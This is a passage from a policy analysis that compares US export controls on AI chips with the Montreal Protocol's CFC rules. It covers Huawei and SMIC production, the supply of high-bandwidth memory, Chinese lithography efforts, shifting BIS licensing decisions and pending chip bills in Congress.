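HFC-134a replaces CFCs in car air conditioning without destroying ozone. A Huawei accelerator trains the same models as an Nvidia one for the same users, so any military uses of those models remain. For the United States, Huawei's chips are therefore more like CFCs made outside the treaty than a substitute like HFC-134a.

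The commercial incentives are reversed too. DuPont could sell the substitute for CFCs itself, but when a Chinese company replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, Huawei gets the money and can spend it on developing its next chip.

A substitute in the treaty's sense would let Chinese companies use AI commercially without helping the army or bringing China closer to the most advanced American models. The United States allowed two things that came close: the H20 chip, which was better suited to running models than to training them, and rented computing, which a supplier can cut off. BIS has now restricted both. Nobody has yet designed a chip that can be used to write advertisements but not to help plan a missile strike, because both tasks use the same arithmetic.

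### Efficient algorithms and the dispute over DeepSeek

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips with more efficient algorithms, much as CFC users sealed leaks and recycled solvent. But sealing a leak gives a refrigerator owner no reason to buy a second refrigerator, whereas AI developers usually respond to cheaper training by training bigger models.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Its engineers also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which it priced at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the chips themselves. Meta used about 31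 million hours of H100 time for the largest Llama 3.1, a comparable model released five months earlier.

Some critics of the controls take this as proof that restricting hardware cannot work. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had already made that argument in *Whack-a-Chip* about Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large model ran on H20s. They think efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the United States built with its controls. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data (training text written by a model), not to the best chips. Others argue that the shortage caused the progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that says the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also treats DeepSeek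 as a case of innovation under constraint.

Defenders of the controls point out that the H800 and H20 were American chips, and argue that the DeepSeek and Tencent examples show only that BIS set its thresholds badly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Amodei thought V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its training cost was roughly what he would expect from the normal fall in such costs.

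The defenders have the better case on V3, because American developers can use the same techniques, many of which DeepSeek published. If both sides need half as much computing, a country with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity. The American researchers and Chatham House have a stronger argument about controls meant to keep a rival below a fixed level of ability, even though DeepSeek's result depended on Nvidia chips.

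### Huawei's output and performance

Nvidia still had 34 percent of China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent, according to the research company IDC's count of chips sold, which Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19 percent. IDC also gave most of the changes from a year earlier, and the 2025 figures below are calculated from them.

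| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.68 million |
| Huawei | Just over 0.30 million | 0.57 million |
| All GPUs | 1.34 million | 0.99 million |
| Other accelerators, mostly Chinese | 0.56 million | 1.02 million |
| Total | 1.90 million | 2.01 million |

IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Counting chips also hides large differences in speed. A Huawei 910C has about five times the TPP of an H20, and a B300 has about four times that of a 910C.

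In October 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said its Ascend accelerators now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures and that nobody has independently checked the claim. It might be true of the second half of the year, although IDC had Nvidia ahead in the first. The belief that Huawei has caught up helps Huawei win customers and helps Nvidia argue that the controls are pointless.

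Xu also admitted that Huawei's chips are individually slower than Nvidia's and that the company cannot make enough of them for its Chinese customers. Huawei therefore links large numbers of chips together and plans no large exports. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, also mentions the shortage and warns that some of the numbers have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet. Huawei now plans to release the training version of its Ascend 960 in early 2027 and the Ascend 970 in 2028. According to the specifications Huawei gave in 2025, the 970 will have a TPP of about 32,000, less than the 36,000 of Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale then. Its planned memory bandwidth looks stronger, at 14,400 gigabytes a second, more than four times that of an H100.

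Prices on the unofficial market suggest that Chinese buyers don't yet see Huawei's chips as equal to Nvidia's. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. The price would probably not have risen so far if Huawei's Ascend servers had met buyers' needs just as well, though a memory shortage has made all servers more expensive.

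### Making advanced chips without EUV

Most of Huawei's newer accelerators depend on SMIC, which has to make them without EUV machines. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that SMIC could make 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter and used 97.3 percent of that capacity. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports record revenue of $3.19 billion, with 90.8 percent from customers in China.

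These totals are a poor guide to SMIC's AI chip output because the company does not publish its capacity or yield at 7 nanometres, the process it uses for those chips. By a rough estimate, Huawei's accelerators may have taken about 1 percent of SMIC's total capacity in the first half of 2026. About 80 dies the size of the 910C's fit on a 12-inch wafer, and the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's AI dies worked, which would leave 32 per wafer. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in those six months. If each had one or two such dies, they would have needed about 3,000 to 6,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's total capacity is equal to roughly 500,000 12-inch wafers a month. The true share is probably lower, since some of the dies came from the stock TSMC had made.

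SMIC reaches 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, and each exposure adds defects. If each extra exposure spoiled 1 percent of the dies, 20 extra exposures would spoil about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Chinese companies claim to get close to 3 nanometres this way, but that most of their advanced production is still around 7. An executive at South Korea's semiconductor industry association told the newspaper that EUV is effectively indispensable below 7 nanometres. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers, but his claim is consistent with TSMC's and Samsung's use of EUV at these sizes.

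Huawei has responded by stacking circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says this raised transistor density by 53.5 percent in its Kirin 9050 phone chips, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. Kiến Thức reports that Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Accelerators use far more power than phone chips, and stacked chips are harder to cool, so the technique may not work in data centres even if it works in phones.

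### High-bandwidth memory

Memory supply may limit China's output of AI accelerators more than SMIC's chip production does. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so half a million chips need 4 million stacks. The United States has barred sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei designs its own but does not say who manufactures it.

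CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the most likely domestic supplier. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, CXMT has made small amounts of HBM3E, a recent generation, for T-Head and Cambricon to test. It hopes to expand production in 2027, but people familiar with the company say it is three to five years behind the leaders. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024 and have since moved on to HBM4.

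*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output worked. Reuters put the figure for SK Hynix at 70 percent, and a source told Reuters that CXMT's product performs more like the previous generation, HBM3. If a batch costs both companies the same to make, a working stack costs CXMT about 2.8 times as much (70 ÷ 25). Chinese chip designers will probably still buy CXMT's memory, because they have few alternatives. Reuters also reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent in September, partly because of the cost of memory.

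### Progress towards Chinese lithography machines

China has moved faster on DUV than on EUV. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making immersion DUV machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML sells more than a hundred a year. A source said that the Chinese machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. For now, it is mainly useful as insurance in case the Dutch government stops ASML from selling or servicing machines in China.

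The EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. It produces EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors, and China's institutes cannot yet match those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's supplier. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China might demonstrate a machine once but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within a decade.

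A brighter light source exposes wafers faster. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV source that it says produces more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV 12 years later, in 2019. China could be faster because it knows that the method works and has ASML machines to copy. But Langdao seems to measure its light where it is produced, before the mirrors absorb much of it, so its source is probably weaker than ASML's early ones.

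### Did the controls spur Chinese chipmaking?

Critics often argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to prevent. They say the controls made foreign chips scarce, so Chinese companies bought domestic ones, and the extra sales paid for better products and factories. So they expect China to become self-sufficient sooner than if it could still buy from Nvidia.

China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan aimed to make 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says that Chinese capacity in older types of chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and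 by 2021 SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining. Beijing would therefore have built much of this industry without the controls.

But American pressure also began before 2022. The United States started pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Jacobs describes the Shenzhen prototype as part of a six-year national effort. If those six years ended around the time Reuters reported on the prototype, the effort began around 2019. The restrictions of 2018 to 2020 may have done more to start Chinese work on lithography than the October 2022 rule did.

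The evidence of a later shift in demand is stronger. CSIS says Chinese companies are buying more domestic chips because they want protection against future controls, officials push them to, and the products have improved. It cites a projection by the research company TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, which is close to IDC's count. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has used Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released software tools that make them easier for other developers to use. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, quotes unnamed industry observers who say that the shift is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Ma writes for Chinese state media, which would like American officials to believe this. SMIC's results are also weak evidence for the claim, because its largest market is consumer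 electronics, and much of the AI-related growth it described was in power, controller and specialty memory chips.

Beijing caused part of the shift itself. After Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. They have since limited purchases of the H200 too. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. According to CNA, officials wanted companies to run their trained models on Chinese chips and save the H200s for training. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the H200 approvals were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal.

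CNA reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* puts Nvidia's sales of all licensed Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sold yet, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

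Even a much smaller stockpile would complicate the spur argument, since it would mean that Chinese companies are short of chips partly because their own government keeps foreign chips out. Restricting imports to give domestic companies time to grow is an old industrial policy. Defenders of the spur argument can reply that Beijing became more determined after Washington suddenly restricted the H20 in April 2025, and ServerNews describes Beijing's measures as a response to that decision. This is plausible, but if it is right, selling China more Nvidia chips now might not slow Huawei much, because Beijing would decide how many to let in.

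Economists have reached conflicting conclusions about how American restrictions affect Chinese innovation. Some find that sanctioned companies produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost American collaborators, while others find that export controls sped up innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in restricted fields with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to the unaffected fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, which the paper suggests may be because the American market was shrinking for them. This fits poorly with the view that restrictions spur innovation, but companies often file patents where they expect to sell, so they may have lost markets without inventing less. Most of this research also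 covers many industries, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

Another part of the argument is that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites one CSIS study that warns of this and another that found no harm to innovation across thirty companies.

### The gap in computing power

The controls could have helped Chinese chipmakers and still left China with less computing power. Suppose that without the controls, China would have imported 4 units of computing power and made 1 itself. If the controls cut its imports to 1 and doubled its own output to 2, its total would fall from 5 to 3. The controls would stop reducing China's total only once the extra domestic output made up for the lost imports.

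IDC's figures suggest that this may already have happened by number of chips. Chinese companies received about 5 percent more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, because shipments of other accelerators rose by more than shipments of GPUs fell. But computing power grew far faster elsewhere. If Epoch AI's trend for the world continues, the Institute for Progress's forecast for China, even counting rented chips, implies that China's share of the world's computing power will fall by about two-fifths in 2027. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credited six years of restrictions with giving the United States a commanding lead in some respects, but was unsure how long the lead would last.

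The controls explain only part of the gap. American companies also spend far more on data centres, and some of the gap is Beijing's choice. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, they would add about 13 percent to the 4.6 million H100 equivalents that the institute estimates China has in 2026.

AI also advances so quickly that a country with far less computing may be only months behind. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train the leading models grows four to five times a year, while better algorithms make each unit of computing nearly three times as effective each year. Together they multiply effective computing by about 13 a year. A country with a tenth of the computing but the same algorithms would therefore be about 11 months behind (12 × log 10 ÷ log 13). This helps explain how China can have far fewer chips and still be only six or seven months behind, especially as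 its developers learn from American models. If progress slowed, the same shortage would put China more months behind.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) questions whether any such gap will last, because export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. That history is a good reason to expect China to make its own advanced chips eventually, but it is much less useful for predicting whether this will take five years or fifteen. If Chinese EUV machines make their first chips in 2030, as insiders expect, large-scale production would come later, after the period that Amodei considers critical. But Huawei does not need EUV to keep increasing its output of 7-nanometre chips, so CXMT's memory yields may matter more than the Shenzhen prototype over the next two or three years.

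## Tightening in stages, and whether the rules last

A company that builds a factory to make substitutes for CFCs or Nvidia's chips is betting that the limit on the original product will still apply when the factory opens. The parties to the Montreal Protocol revised the rich countries' CFC timetable twice and made it stricter both times. BIS has tightened and loosened the chip rules, sometimes within a few months.

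### Adjustments and amendments

One of the two ways the parties can change the treaty is an adjustment, which changes the timetable or the ozone depletion potential of a chemical already on the treaty's list. The Ozone Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. If 150 parties voted, 110 of them Article 5 countries, those 110 could reach the required 100 votes by themselves, but they would still need 21 of the other 40. In practice, the parties have agreed on adjustments by consensus.

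An adjustment binds every party, including any that opposed it, six months after the UN formally notifies them, and no parliament has to approve it. A government that cannot accept the change can leave the treaty, but only with a year's notice. In the United States, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require EPA to speed up the American timetable if the parties speed up theirs.

An amendment changes the text of the treaty, usually to add chemicals, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, the parties used both methods. Their adjustments to the CFC and halon timetables took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and the solvent trichloroethane, did not have enough ratifications to take effect until August 1992. Almost nine years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, 34 of the 198 had still not ratified it.

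Governments that joined the treaty therefore accepted in advance that others could speed up cuts to the chemicals they had already agreed to limit, but they kept a veto over limits on any other chemicals.

### The CFC timetable

Each meeting set dates for the industrialised countries, measured against their 1986 levels:

| Meeting | Cut of at least half | Further step | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
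| Montreal, September 1987 | 50 percent from mid-1998 | None | None |
| London, June 1990 | 50 percent from 1995 | 85 percent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75 percent from 1994 | None | 1996 |

Companies had almost ten years' notice of the phase-out agreed at London. Copenhagen moved it forward by four years, but still left them three years to prepare.

Reinstein, who negotiated for the United States at all three meetings, says in his ADST interview that the signal to industry worked. By 1990 companies had made enough progress on substitutes that governments could replace the halving with a phase-out. The stricter timetable then gave the companies more reason to invest.

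Companies needed to trust the timetable before they would invest in CFC substitutes. Suppose a plant for a substitute costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year for five years, or 150 in total, if CFCs disappear on time. If governments give up on the limit, it earns nothing, because CFCs are much cheaper. Ignoring interest, the plant is worth building only if the company thinks the limit has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. A stricter timetable doesn't hurt the company, which starts selling earlier.

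The timetable could hurt companies that invested in a substitute the parties later restricted, as happened with HCFCs, which the parties agreed at Copenhagen to phase out. Reinstein recalls that negotiators settled the terms informally in Brussels beforehand and included a gradual phase-out for servicing existing equipment. The timetable they adopted required industrialised countries to cut HCFCs by 99.5 percent by 2020 and let them use the remaining 0.5 percent until 2030. Someone who bought an air conditioner in 1993 could therefore expect to find gas for repairs for the machine's likely lifetime.

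### Changes to the chip rules since 2022

The chip rules have no timetable. The table below lists the main decisions and the best Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could legally buy after each one.

| Date | Decision | Best Nvidia chip for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that are fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed test and adds a density test | H20 |
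| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | H20 |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Nothing comparable |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 for a share of revenue | H20 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump allows H200 sales and BIS changes its licensing policy | H200 |
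| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting and sales to five more countries | H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |

BIS published revised rules on 17 October 2023 and gave exporters 30 days to prepare. Six days later the government told Nvidia that the licensing requirement applied to its chips immediately. On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List along with the new controls on memory and tools. Both revisions mainly closed gaps that had become obvious, so a careful company might have expected them, though not when they would come.

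The decisions of 2025 were harder to predict. On 9 April, the government imposed the H20 requirement in a letter to Nvidia, without publishing a rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster say that BIS promised a replacement without specifying what it would contain, and that companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still mattered. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule 18 months later.

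In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would license the H20 after all. The next month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so 15 percent would have come to less than $8 million.

In December 2025, some weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express, the January rule required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips and buyers to follow screening procedures. It also limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity that went to American customers.

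Few chips shipped at first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

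Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that is at most about 89,000 H200s, a tenth of the approved number. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, though the permission is still in force.

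That same week Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in "two years or three years", when Nvidia had something better. *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* (The Straits Times) quotes him as saying "if I were here, I would say, go ahead", and notes that his term ends in January 2029. Less than two weeks later, *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported that he had ruled out the sales. The statements are compatible if he meant that China cannot have Blackwells yet, but neither commits his successor.

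### How the rules get reversed

The first cause is the freedom Congress has given the executive branch. In four years officials have changed the controls by publishing rules, writing to one company, announcing that they would not enforce a rule, and changing how they judge applications. BIS can publish a rule before taking comments, as it did in November 2026. Officials can also change how fast they issue licences. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. None of these steps needs a vote in Congress or another government's agreement, so the next official can undo them just as easily.

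The government has also started to earn money from licences. The 15 percent arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published any regulation to implement the payment. The H200 policy avoids the constitutional problem by taxing imports instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, and after testing they go to China.

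If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $6 billion, roughly a tenth of a percent of federal revenue. The actual sales would have raised at most $600 million. Officials are unlikely to set security policy for sums this small. But the payment makes a licence look like something the government sells, so buyers can reasonably ask what else it would sell them. The payment also weakens the argument to the Dutch and Japanese governments that their companies should give up Chinese sales for security.

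A third cause is that the government uses chip controls to bargain with China. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then shelved the extension under that autumn's trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says that Trump put off tougher chip limits before his November 2026 visit to China, and quotes him as explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Yet the Commerce Department released the rule on renting the same day. American officials were then under pressure over Megaspeed, and that pressure seems to have outweighed the wish not to offend China.

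A government can use an export control as a bargaining tool only if it might really lift the control. This is a serious difference from the Montreal Protocol, where the threat to restrict trade worked because other countries expected it to last until they joined. Chip companies and foreign governments therefore have to predict how talks on tariffs and farm exports will go, as well as how BIS will view the technology.

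Departments also disagree about what the policy is. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the Commerce Department's inaction on suspected chip diversion. Bessent then complained publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List ten days later.

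Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But 11 months earlier, Trump had announced the sale to China of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. Either Bessent had misunderstood the policy or the president had told different people different things. A company applying for an H200 licence that week could not have known whose account to rely on.

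American officials disagreed about CFCs too. In 1987 the EPA objected to the compromise on measuring consumption, and Reinstein overruled the agency. But once governments had adopted the treaty, an official who had lost the argument could not reopen it by delaying paperwork, because other countries' limits depended on the same text.

### The case for flexibility

Defenders of the current approach say that chip rules have to change as chips do. Kessler said in January 2026 that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". His argument has some support, because by total processing performance (TPP), BIS had moved its line in step with the best chips. The October 2022 threshold of 4,800 TPP was about 30 percent of an H100's TPP. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, that chip's TPP was about 29 percent of the B300's TPP of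 around 53,800.

The comparison is less favourable for memory. An H200 reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for a B300, so it trails the best chip by much less when running models than when training them. The number of chips also matters, and the approvals for 880,000 went far beyond keeping a ratio constant.

BIS could also adjust its limits without surprising companies. For example, it could announce that Chinese companies may buy chips with up to 30 percent of the TPP of the best chip on sale, and recalculate the limit every January. Nvidia could then work out several years ahead when it could sell a given chip. Trump's remark about selling Blackwells once something has superseded them is a rough version of such a rule, without a number or any legal force. The Montreal Protocol's parties have also changed their limits as technology improved, but at scheduled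 meetings, with advice from a standing panel and at least six months' notice of any proposal.

Another defence is that the reversals have been temporary. Morrison Foerster acknowledge that the path since 2022 "has not been linear" but say the long-term trend towards tighter controls is clear. They are right about most of the system. BIS has added controls on memory, tools, foundries, more countries and rented computing, and has withdrawn few of them apart from the Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.

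The trend is weaker for direct sales of chips to China. The H200 has the arithmetic speed of the H800 and much faster links, so in 2026 Chinese companies could legally buy a better chip than any Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there under the controls. But the H200 was further behind the best chip available to Americans than the H800 had been in 2023. Whether this counts as loosening depends on whether the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of computing or behind the United States.

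### Bills that would put the controls into law

Some members of Congress want to take these decisions away from the executive branch. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval the bills needed. Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

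The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act, the bill on allies' chipmaking tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

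The versions of the Overwatch Act differ widely in how long the ban would last. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say the updated bill would make it permanent. An 18-month ban passed in December 2026 could end in June 2028, before the earliest date Trump suggested for selling Blackwells and while he is still in office. It would also end automatically, so supporters would have to pass another law to keep it. The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC production, by contrast, stays in place unless the parties agree to relax it.

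Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes an earlier House version, which a committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to Lau and colleagues, but they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. This version would therefore mostly give Congress a month's warning and a chance to embarrass the administration.

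The election has made both parties want to act quickly. Bills not passed by early January 2027 expire with the old Congress. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, argues that Republican leaders would rather settle the terms now than leave them to a Democratic majority. Both parties' House leaders support adding chip restrictions. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that favours tighter rules, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became public, so the chance is probably higher now.

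Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign a defence bill because he wants the military spending in it. But Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the Overwatch Act, has also lost at a late stage before. Negotiators removed his GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing. Eastland notes that the new bills have already survived the stage at which the White House usually asks for changes.

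Even a permanent law would leave a lot to officials. If it banned Blackwell-class chips, they would still decide how many H200s China may buy, and the Commerce Department would still have to investigate violations. The Business Times article warns that "statutes the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend". But a president who wanted to allow Blackwell sales would first have to persuade Congress, which is a much bigger obstacle than the president faced over the H200.

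### Planning five years ahead

One test of whether rules last is to compare what people could read in them on a given date with the rules in force five years later. In the summer of 1990, the rules set the 1995 limit on CFCs at 50 percent of the 1986 level. The actual limit in 1995 was 25 percent. Refrigerator makers had more than a year's notice of the stricter limit, and if a company had started redesigning its refrigerators in 1990, the change made that decision look better.

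The chip controls are only four years old, but even shorter business plans based on them have already failed. Nvidia introduced the H800 in early 2023 and lost the right to sell it that October. It sold the H20 for a little over a year before the April 2025 letter. Its licensed H200 business stopped less than a year after the licensing rule. Each chip met the rules in force when Nvidia designed it or applied to sell it.

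Data centre operators in Southeast Asia have to plan for longer. Suppose a Malaysian company bought H100s in May 2025, after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, and expected to rent them to a Chinese customer for five years. It must stop after 21 months, about a third of the planned term, unless it has a licence by 17 February 2027. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* points out that export rules usually govern future shipments, whereas this one also applies to existing leases. The operator may lose little while American companies are short of computing power and willing to take over the chips, but if demand fell, it would have to absorb the loss.

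Allied governments also have to plan around a policy that Chatham House calls "inconsistent and mercurial". The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a short provision in the defence bill could affect a large part of its business.

Companies could have predicted some of the rules. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and since October 2022 neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its best data-centre chips there. A company could reasonably assume that both restrictions will last until 2031. It could not assume the same about the rules for chips one or two generations old, rented computing or sales to countries such as Malaysia, and most of the legal trade depends on those rules.

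Chinese chipmakers may find it easier to plan than Nvidia does. In the earlier example, a substitute plant is worth building if the limit has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. An investor in Huawei's or CXMT's factories similarly has to estimate how likely Nvidia is to stay out of the Chinese market, which is hard to judge from Washington's decisions. Beijing has reduced the risk of Nvidia's return by discouraging H20 purchases and holding back H200s that Washington had approved. Beijing's policy has also shifted, and it let some companies import H200s in 2026, but it has consistently kept a large part of the market for Chinese suppliers.

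## Trade measures, and China's retaliation with minerals

China has restricted imports of some American chips, and since 2023 it has also restricted exports of metals that American factories need. Most of those export restrictions came soon after a new American restriction. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, but none of them retaliated like this, and nearly all of them joined.

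### What Article 4 bans

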